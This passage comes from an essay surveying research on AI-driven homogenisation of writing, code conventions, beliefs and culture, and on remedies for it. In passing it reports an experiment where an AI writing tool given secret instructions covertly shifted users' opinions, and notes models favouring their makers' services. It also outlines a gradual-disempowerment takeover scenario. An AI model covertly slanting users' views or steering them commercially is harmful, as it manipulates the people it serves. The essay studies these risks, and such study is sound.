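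Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found the same order of loss in prose. Over ten rounds of self-training with two models, rare grammatical forms disappeared before common ones, and regular word forms replaced irregular ones. They also tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each round. The text preserved its systematic link between form and meaning when they kept the passages that best conveyed their content to a reader, but not when they kept passages at random. Such a filter protects features that make text useful, so it might do little to protect an arbitrary choice such as max_length or maxLength.

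### Keeping the older data

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training a series of small language models on short children's stories. Errors on unseen stories rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested the value of keeping the starting data, not the value of human writing.

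They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler kind of model. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much to the upper bound on the error as the first round does. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

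Models can lose variety even when their error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on pictures of faces and kept all the data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Similarly, a coding model could keep writing correct programs but stop using less common styles.

Researchers still disagree about how harmful model-written data are, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They judged catastrophic failure unlikely, because developers keep old data and improve their filters, but expected models to lose some rare content. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when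 data accumulate, the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data.

The amount of model-written text has grown quickly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages in a large public archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Language models get much of their training text from web pages like those in the archive. Models have kept improving over this period, so catastrophic model collapse has not happened, but they may still have lost rare content.

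### Self-training on code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested self-training on four small coding models. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further on those. Some filters were fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled or was too repetitive, while others used scores from the model itself. The table shows how many problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a standard programming test, with the best-scoring filter of each kind.

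| Model | Before self-training | No filter | Fixed check | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse with every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that self-training needs checks that don't depend on the model. These results only weakly support this, since filtering by the models' own scores gave the best result for three of the four models. The fixed checks were also easy to pass, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

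The experiment is closer to Shumailov and colleagues' harsher condition than to ordinary development, where new code adds to a large stock of older human-written code. It also measured whether programs worked, not whether their naming or structure became more alike.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more apparent authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Over time, this loop could reduce the variety of beliefs and entrench a false one.

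Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier estimates. So they count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

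The outcome depends on λ₁, the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and λ₂, the weight each person gives the AI's report. Confidence that goes from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows until new measurements hardly matter, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the result is exactly 1. Raising both weights to 0.11 gives 1.21, which is enough for lock-in.

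Lock-in seems almost unavoidable for an AI with millions of users only if the weight it gives each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If its weights for all the people instead add up to 1, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the formula reduces to λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

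Similar double counting could occur with programming conventions, even though no convention is the correct one. A programmer might see `item_count` throughout recent code and conclude that most colleagues prefer it, when an assistant chose nearly all of those names.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with different views on a question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that summarised everyone's views. On all four questions, the group converged on a position near one end of the scale. This shows that the process can happen in ordinary language, but the agents were copies of one model and were told how much to trust the authority. Real people might argue, lose interest or distrust the authority.

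### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They arranged the concepts from users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how far apart two random concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers expected variety to fall over time, and the trend to turn downward whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one. Variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three version changes they could test. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

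Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped at those dates. A new version may be better at some tasks or answer differently, which could change what people ask for even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues also assume, without showing, that each new version learned from people influenced by earlier versions. Messages to a chatbot are mostly requests, so they are a poor guide to what people believe or how they write elsewhere.

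Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the usual remedies for model collapse can't undo a change in people. A developer can keep old data or pay people to write new examples, but if the model has already changed the writers' habits, the new examples will carry its influence. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, add that the social part of the loop can continue without retraining. For example, programmers may copy names that an agent left in a project, and newcomers may copy those programmers.

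### A worked example of the loop

A simple calculation shows how the feedback loop could make a convention nearly universal. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose programmers have two conventions to choose from, and a share *x* of new code uses the first. In each round, a new model learns from current code, and a share *a* of choices follows that model, either because it writes the code or because people copy its habits. The other choices stay as they were:

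next x = (1 − a)x + a·g(x)

Here g(x) is the earlier sharpening formula, which gives the model's share when people's share is *x*. The table starts at 60%, with *a* = 0.3 and a sharpening strength of *k* = 2.

| Round | Share of code using the convention | Share in the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
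| 5 | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 99.7% |

In the first round, the share rises from 60% to 62.8% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 69.2%). The next model learns from this slightly larger majority and exaggerates it again, so the share keeps rising toward 100%, even though the model never influences more than 30% of choices in a round. With *k* = 1, the model would use each convention as often as people do, and the share would stay at 60% whatever the value of *a*.

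Training on the original code would limit the drift, but a model that sharpens would still change what people do. If every new model learned only from the original code, each would choose the convention 69.2% of the time, and the overall share would level off there. If the training data were half original code and half current code, the share would level off at 90%.

People also make some choices without following either the model or existing practice. Suppose a share *m* of choices is made afresh in each round, split evenly between the two conventions:

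next x = (1 − m)[(1 − a)x + a·g(x)] + m/2

To see whether an even split is stable, start with a small lead, such as 51% to 49%. At *k* = 2 the model turns 51% into about 52%, which doubles the convention's distance from 50%. More generally, sharpening multiplies a small distance by *k*. The other choices leave it unchanged, and the fresh choices shrink it, so after one round it has been multiplied by:

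(1 − m)(1 + a(k − 1))

An even split is stable only if this number is below 1. With *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, *m* must be above about 0.23. Below that, one convention dominates without becoming universal.

| Share of choices made afresh | Where a convention that starts at 60% ends up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 25% | 50% |

Nobody has measured *a*, *k* or *m* for a programming convention. There are estimates of how much code AI writes, but *a* also includes code that people write in the model's style. The length of a round is also unclear, because model developers don't say how much recent code each new model learns from. The calculation leaves out style guides, differences between companies' models, and people who deliberately avoid a model's style, any of which could matter more than the exact values of *a*, *k* and *m*.

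### Early chance and increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between two technologies, A and B, in a random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which Arthur calls increasing returns.

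Suppose people gain 10 points from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 points for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. If technology A gets more than 20 adopters ahead of technology B, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Which technology gets that lead first depends on who happens to arrive early, so the winner need not be the better one.

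The loop calculation has the same sensitivity near an even split. With no fresh choices, a convention that starts at 51% reaches about 63% after ten rounds, while one that starts at 49% falls to about 37%. Chance should therefore matter most for new choices with no clear leader, unlike snake_case, which already had a large lead in Python before AI models arrived.

In Arthur's model, however, the majority grows because people gain from joining it, while in the loop calculation, sharpening enlarges the majority even if nobody benefits. Libraries may face both pressures, since a popular library attracts more contributors and models tend to write better code with it.

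### Has the loop closed in code?

No study has shown the whole feedback loop in code, in which models change how people program and those people's code then trains new models. The training data are the hardest part to check. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies behind leading open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't release the data from their first stage of training. Agents have built many recent public projects, so anyone who trains a model on new GitHub code will probably include a lot of model output. That would be self-training, which wouldn't show that programmers had changed.

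Data filtering can also spread a convention without involving programmers. Fujii and colleagues started with about 41 million samples of public Python code. They removed those that wouldn't compile, then those that scored below 7 out of 10 with the linter pylint, which left 24.1 million. They had a language model rewrite these samples to follow Google's Python style guide, including its advice on descriptive names, and then rewrite them again to be more efficient and self-contained.

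Rewriting training code for style alone improved a model's scores on two programming tests by more than 7 points, so model developers have a practical reason to make their training data more uniform. A model trained on the rewritten code can learn one consistent style even if the original public code was varied. The rewriting could also weaken the feedback loop, because it would remove any new habits that programmers had picked up, along with their old ones.

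Even a filter that doesn't rewrite code can favour some styles. Fujii and colleagues describe Stack-Edu, a dataset whose makers had a language model rate 500,000 pieces of code for educational value and structure. The makers then used those ratings to train the filters that chose the rest of the data. If the model gave higher ratings to code in its own style, that style would become more common in the dataset.

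Developers can also train coding models by rewarding them for writing programs that pass tests, instead of training them on human examples. This reduces the role of human code, but it doesn't necessarily restore variety. Suppose a model writes 80 programs with snake_case and 20 with camelCase, and 60% of each group passes. Then 48 snake_case programs and 12 camelCase programs pass, so snake_case still makes up 80% of the successful programs. If the model is better at the style it uses more and only half of the camelCase programs pass, snake_case's share rises to about 83%. Pass rates could differ much more between libraries, because the choice of library affects how well a program works.

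Later training can also override what a model learned from public code. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that studies most consistently identify post-training as the main cause of narrow output. A model's habit can disappear from later models even after people have started to copy it, as happened with "delve".

Researchers could test the loop by training several small models with the same method on different data. The first would learn from code published before 2021, the second from the same amount of recent code, and the third from recent code that programmers wrote under supervision without AI. If the second model's defaults were closer than the first's to those of today's assistants, but the third's weren't, model-written code would be the likely cause. If the third model's defaults were closer too, that would suggest that people's own habits had changed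 enough to affect a model. The supervised code would have to come from both programmers who had used assistants and similar programmers who hadn't, because otherwise an ordinary change in fashion could produce the same result.

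## When does convergence do harm, and what works against it?

A convention that spreads through the feedback loop may do no harm, and some uniformity is useful. Programmers adopted formatters to make code more uniform, and many welcome the result. How much people lose depends on what the alternatives were worth. A second way to write max_length is worth very little, but a minority language may be the only one some people share with their grandparents.

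### What a shared style is good for

People who join a project have to read its code before they can change it, and a consistent style makes that easier. NUS Computing's *Can I Touch Your Code* (2026) describes a study by Hahn Jungpil of the National University of Singapore and two colleagues of 1,817 JavaScript projects on GitHub. Their software scanned more than five million files and recorded dozens of style choices in each, such as indentation, name format and loop type. The researchers then measured how much style varied within each file and between the files of a project.

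Projects with a less consistent style made significantly less progress, whether measured by changed lines, closed issues or accepted pull requests. One would-be contributor had to ask which standard to follow, because some files indented lines by two spaces, some by four and others with tabs. In projects divided into independent parts, the link between inconsistency and slower progress was weaker for differences between files, but not for differences within a single file. The link was stronger where contributors worked separately, each adding to what the last one had left.

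This is a correlation, and a well-run project probably both enforces a style and attracts contributors. The results also don't separate the effect of names from the effect of spacing.

Conventions help mainly by making the code within a project consistent, which doesn't require different projects to match. Uniformity across projects helps people who move between them, but AI could increase it while making each project less consistent. Suppose one project uses snake_case for all its names and another for none, and agents then write half the names in each, using snake_case 80% of the time. The projects move to 90% and 40% snake_case, so the gap between them halves. But two random names within a project, which used to always match, now match only 82% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. Agents that followed the naming style of the surrounding code would avoid this. NUS Computing warns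 that AI tools often don't follow the surrounding style, and that colleagues who use different tools add different styles.

### When everyone relies on the same system

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. Similarly, in an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

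In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

In a simplified example, one of three candidates is strong and the other two are equally weak. The algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 85% of the time, and a human evaluator does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank the strong candidate last. The evaluators and the algorithm make their mistakes independently.

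| Rankings in use | Chance that Firm 1 hires the strong candidate | Chance that Firm 2 does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use evaluators | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 an evaluator | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm misses the strong candidate, both firms miss that candidate, whereas a second evaluator has a 70% chance of catching the first one's mistake.

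Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm would have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss can be small, though. If a faulty ranking in the example were as likely to put the strong candidate second as last, the chance that either firm hires that person would be 92.5% with the shared algorithm and 93.25% with two evaluators.

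In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss: when firms choose rankings in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

The proof starts with the people each firm would hire under the best arrangement. If, when firms act in their own interest, rivals hire people worth at least half of that total first, then the firms as a group have hired at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could get it by switching rankings. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be hiring people worth at least that much.

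The guarantee holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that rankings are at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as rankings become more biased, and getting only half of the best possible result would still be a serious loss.

Shared systems can also make mistakes about the same people everywhere. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and make their mistakes independently, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If they use the same system, all three reject the same 20%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data made failures overlap more. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks.

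None of this applies to variable names, since a program runs the same whatever its variables are called. It applies partly to libraries. Suppose each library has a 1% chance of developing a serious security flaw each year. If 100 projects use 100 different libraries, a flaw will probably affect at least one project but almost never more than five. If they all use the same library, there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all 100 are vulnerable at once. The average is one affected project a year in both cases, but a simultaneous failure is harder to deal with. A popular library may also have fewer flaws, because more people check it.

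The hiring result itself doesn't apply to libraries, because it depends on only one firm being able to hire the best candidate. Any number of projects can use the best library.

### Fewer people try the alternatives

A default can keep people from finding out that something else works better. Suppose a new library is better than the usual one, and each of 100 teams has a 2% chance of trying it. The chance that at least one team tries it is 87%. If 90 of the teams accept an assistant's default without looking further, that chance falls to 18%.

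Rios-Sialer argues more broadly for protecting what is rare. Unusual knowledge often leads to new ideas, and unusual cases can matter out of proportion to their number, as when a rare pattern exposes a security flaw. This is a good argument for variety in methods, libraries and ideas, but a weak one for variety in names, because writing `num_items` instead of `item_count` is unlikely to lead to a discovery.

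Groups that use a language model may produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups that simply combine their own, according to a summary of research by Sourati and colleagues from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. Members may not notice this loss, because people often come up with more ideas, in more detail, when they use a model.

Convergence may also affect science. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more uniform?"; Liu, 2026), a newspaper report based on a *Nature* feature, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. Since ChatGPT's release, scientists have each published more articles, and the articles have become more alike in both content and style. This doesn't prove that scientists are overlooking good ideas, since articles can also become more alike when many people take up a productive question.

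In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study when reliance on AI could lead to "cultural collapse", in which people vary and innovate less and culture improves more slowly. They compared people who use AI to complement their own work with people who use it as a substitute. They see competition between groups as a possible safeguard, because a group can benefit from its members' exploration even if each member would find it easier to leave the work to AI.

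Uniform parts can also make it easier to create something new. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that when AI flattens knowledge within a field, it also turns that knowledge into consistent modules that people can recombine across fields. Whether they do depends on how they use AI. Programmers already build new things from standard libraries in this way. Daniotti and colleagues found that heavier AI use was associated with more new combinations of libraries, which fits this argument but doesn't show that the combinations were useful.

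### Languages and local forms

People could reverse most changes in programming conventions, but a language may be lost for good once nobody speaks it. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, uses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, to explain how AI could contribute to such a loss. If an assistant works badly in Hakka, speakers may switch to a dominant language to get a task done, even if they value Hakka as much as before. They then produce less new Hakka text for later models to learn from.

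An assistant that works well in Hakka could cause a different problem. If it always writes one standard variety, people could see more Hakka while the differences between its dialects shrink. Counting the languages an AI model supports would not reveal either problem.

Chang offers these as hypotheses and reports no measurements. People also switch languages for reasons unrelated to AI, and whether parents speak Hakka to their children probably matters much more than whether a chatbot does. An assistant could even help, for example by explaining Hakka expressions to people who grew up hearing the language but never learned it well.

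There is better evidence on local styles within a single language. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian participants write essays more like Americans do. The researchers call this a form of cultural imperialism and suggest that it could eventually make people feel that their own culture is inferior, but the experiment didn't measure how the writers felt about their culture.

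Variable names are a minor case of the same problem, because most are already in English or based on it. But some programmers use their own language. If an assistant replaces `longitud_maxima` with `max_length`, the code becomes easier for people abroad to read and perhaps harder for some of the people who work on it.

### The influence of a few companies

The companies behind the most popular models could influence culture without meaning to. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites a French Senate report warning that the dominance of AI by "Anglo-Saxon actors" could greatly strengthen the cultural hegemony of the United States. Jill Walker Rettberg gives a similar warning in the Center for Digital Narrative's *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*. She writes that generative AI is likely to push human expression into the patterns of its largely American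 training data if people don't take its cultural side seriously.

These are predictions, but there is some evidence that a model's slant can change people's opinions. Liu describes research in which an AI writing tool had secret instructions to be positive or negative about social media. The tool affected what people wrote, and surveys weeks later still found an influence on their views of topics such as social media and the death penalty. Because the researchers chose the slant, this is better evidence of what a company could do deliberately than of what companies are doing by accident.

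People who use a model to write an email may not expect it to favor a point of view. Newspapers can also sway their readers, but those readers usually know the paper's politics and can buy a different one.

In code, this kind of influence is mostly commercial. Catal and colleagues found that several models favoured their own company's services, which could bring that company customers, whereas no company gains anything comparable when programmers use a name like max_length.

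### Could cultural drift weaken human control?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society in small steps, without a sudden leap in AI or an openly hostile system. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, vote and take part. If AI does more of that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. A culture made largely by AI could also drift away from human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses its potential.

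Rios-Sialer connects this argument to homogenisation. Each narrowing of people's choices looks small, but together they could reduce human influence over culture. Convergence alone would be far from enough to cause this. People would also have to adopt values or habits that work against their interests, and then be unable to change course. Everyone writing snake_case would meet neither condition. A society that could no longer maintain its software without AI would be more worrying, but the concern would be the loss of skill rather than variety.

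*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because AI companies need electricity, chips, investors and customers, and so rely on the same economies and governments that would be changing. If institutions stopped working for most people, the resulting conflict could slow AI progress. But institutions might keep serving AI companies well while serving everyone else badly, so the objection weakens these scenarios without ruling them out.

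### The case that culture will stay varied

Liu reports that Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that globalisation has reduced variety on some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. According to the same article, some people avoid words that sound like AI because they want to be distinctive, as seems to have happened with "delve".

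Earlier media offer some support for this view. Printing helped standardize the spelling of major languages, and national broadcasting brought the same voices into millions of homes. But printing also made it cheaper to publish unusual opinions, and broadcasting led to new kinds of music and comedy. In *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation*, Elgammal (2026) reports the common reply that people fear cultural decline whenever a new technology appears, but argues that this time stagnation has already begun.

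The comparison has limits, because a printing press doesn't choose the words. Liu writes that Sourati and colleagues regard this as the main difference, because earlier technologies carried information, while generative AI also shapes it. People also know that others watch the same television programmes, but two people who get the same idea from a chatbot may each think that nobody else has it.

An AI model's choice of words can also add variety. *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann, Acerbi and colleagues, describes machines as a source of new cultural traits as well as an influence on which ones spread. Go players, for example, have learned new opening moves from AI.

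Simulations of cultural change give some support to both sides. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2008) describes political scientist Robert Axelrod's explanation of why contact doesn't erase all of people's differences. In his model, people become more alike when they interact, but they interact only if they already have something in common. Neighbouring groups that no longer share anything stop influencing each other and remain different. The GitHub naming data also show convergence alongside local differences, since collaborators still name things more alike than distant programmers do.

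A companion paper, *The Robustness of Cultural Homophily*, describes a challenge to this result. Klemm and colleagues found that if people occasionally change a trait at random, the whole population drifts toward one culture. A random change can give two separate groups a trait in common, which lets them influence each other again. A widely used AI model might have a similar effect, because it can influence people in both groups even if the groups have no traits in common.

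Acerbi's argument is most convincing for things that people can easily invent again, such as slang, jokes and styles of writing. It is less reassuring about languages, because a new online subculture doesn't replace a language that has disappeared.

### Keeping a project's own conventions

A team can protect its conventions by writing them down for both people and agents, but many projects don't. In the Singapore study, coding standards were in place in only about 27% of the observations, most of which date from before AI coding assistants were common.

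Written rules don't always work. Wang and colleagues found that style instructions could make an older model write fewer correct programs, although current agents may handle them better. Automatic checks may also miss problems. NUS Computing cites an analysis of 470 pull requests in which AI-assisted code had more spacing errors and mismatched names, even in projects with formatters and linters.

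These results concern correctness and consistency. To test whether instructions also preserve variety between projects, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks in many projects, with and without each project's instructions. If the instructions preserve variety, naming should differ more between projects when the agent has them.

Using another company's model is a less dependable remedy, because it may well offer the same ideas. According to The Decoder, Jiang and colleagues collected metaphors for time from 25 models and found that the metaphors clustered around two, a river and a weaver.

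### Asking for variety only where it helps

The simplest request for variety is to ask a model for several different answers. This is usually better than raising the temperature, which Rios-Sialer notes adds more incoherence than novelty. But a general request to "be different" can produce the wrong kind of variety. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, therefore sorted requests into eight types, according to what a useful difference would be. Four of them are:

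| Type of task | Example | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| A problem with one solution | Find how many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Elements such as theme, tone and structure |

In their method, the model first identifies the type of task and is then told to produce the kind of variety that suits it. For a maths problem, the model is told that there is one correct answer and that it should find different ways to reach it.

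They tested the method on 344 requests with five models, collecting five answers to each request. When a question had only one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity led to about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the new method, the three commercial models consistently gave a single answer. On maths problems, general requests for diversity didn't produce different approaches, while the new method produced about two or three. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, the new method made their answers 1.6 to 3.5 times as spread out, depending on the model.

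More variety came with a large drop in quality on general measures, but the drop was negligible on average when AI judges used a checklist written for each request. On the checklists, the drop was more noticeable for the two open models, which identified the type of task correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

AI judges also decided which answers were meaningfully different. They agreed closely with a small group of people who labelled 105 pairs of answers. But the judges used the same definitions of variety that the models had received as instructions, so the test favoured the new method. Three of the five models also served as judges.

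Users' work may still converge even if each user gets five different answers, because most of them may take the first answer or like the same one best.

Names need a different approach, because variety within a project does harm. A tool that picked a new style for every function would cause the inconsistency that the Singapore study linked to slower progress. To add variety without that harm, a tool would have to vary its default style between new projects and keep to one style within each. For most names, the benefit would hardly justify the trouble.

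Asking for alternatives makes more sense for libraries and languages, since the models that Twist and colleagues tested often recommended a language other than their default. But having a person choose among the alternatives may matter, because a list of them didn't reliably reduce the bias that Catal and colleagues measured.

### Changing how models learn

Developers can also reward variety during post-training, when much of the narrowing seems to happen. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called DARLING, which Jain and colleagues describe as rewarding quality and diversity together. Suppose a model writes five equally good poems, four of them about a river. Training that rewards only quality would treat all five the same, while DARLING would favour the one about something else.

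DARLING uses the same measure of diversity for every task, which could encourage differences where they aren't wanted. Jain and colleagues replaced that measure with their own task-specific judges. In preliminary experiments, this increased useful variety more than either DARLING or a standard training method. It also let them reduce variety on requests that should have a single answer.

Another proposal is to change the standards used to judge answers. An article from USC Dornsife explains that AI companies employ reviewers from many countries but train them to apply standardised Western criteria. The researchers it describes recommend using several cultural standards instead. This could make one style less likely to win every comparison, but a model trained this way might still give most users the same answer.

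Giving a model more information about a culture is not enough by itself. Chang cites experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which access to a search engine improved models' scores on factual questions about cultures. But the models didn't seem correspondingly more familiar with the culture to human judges, and search access sometimes led to more stereotypes.
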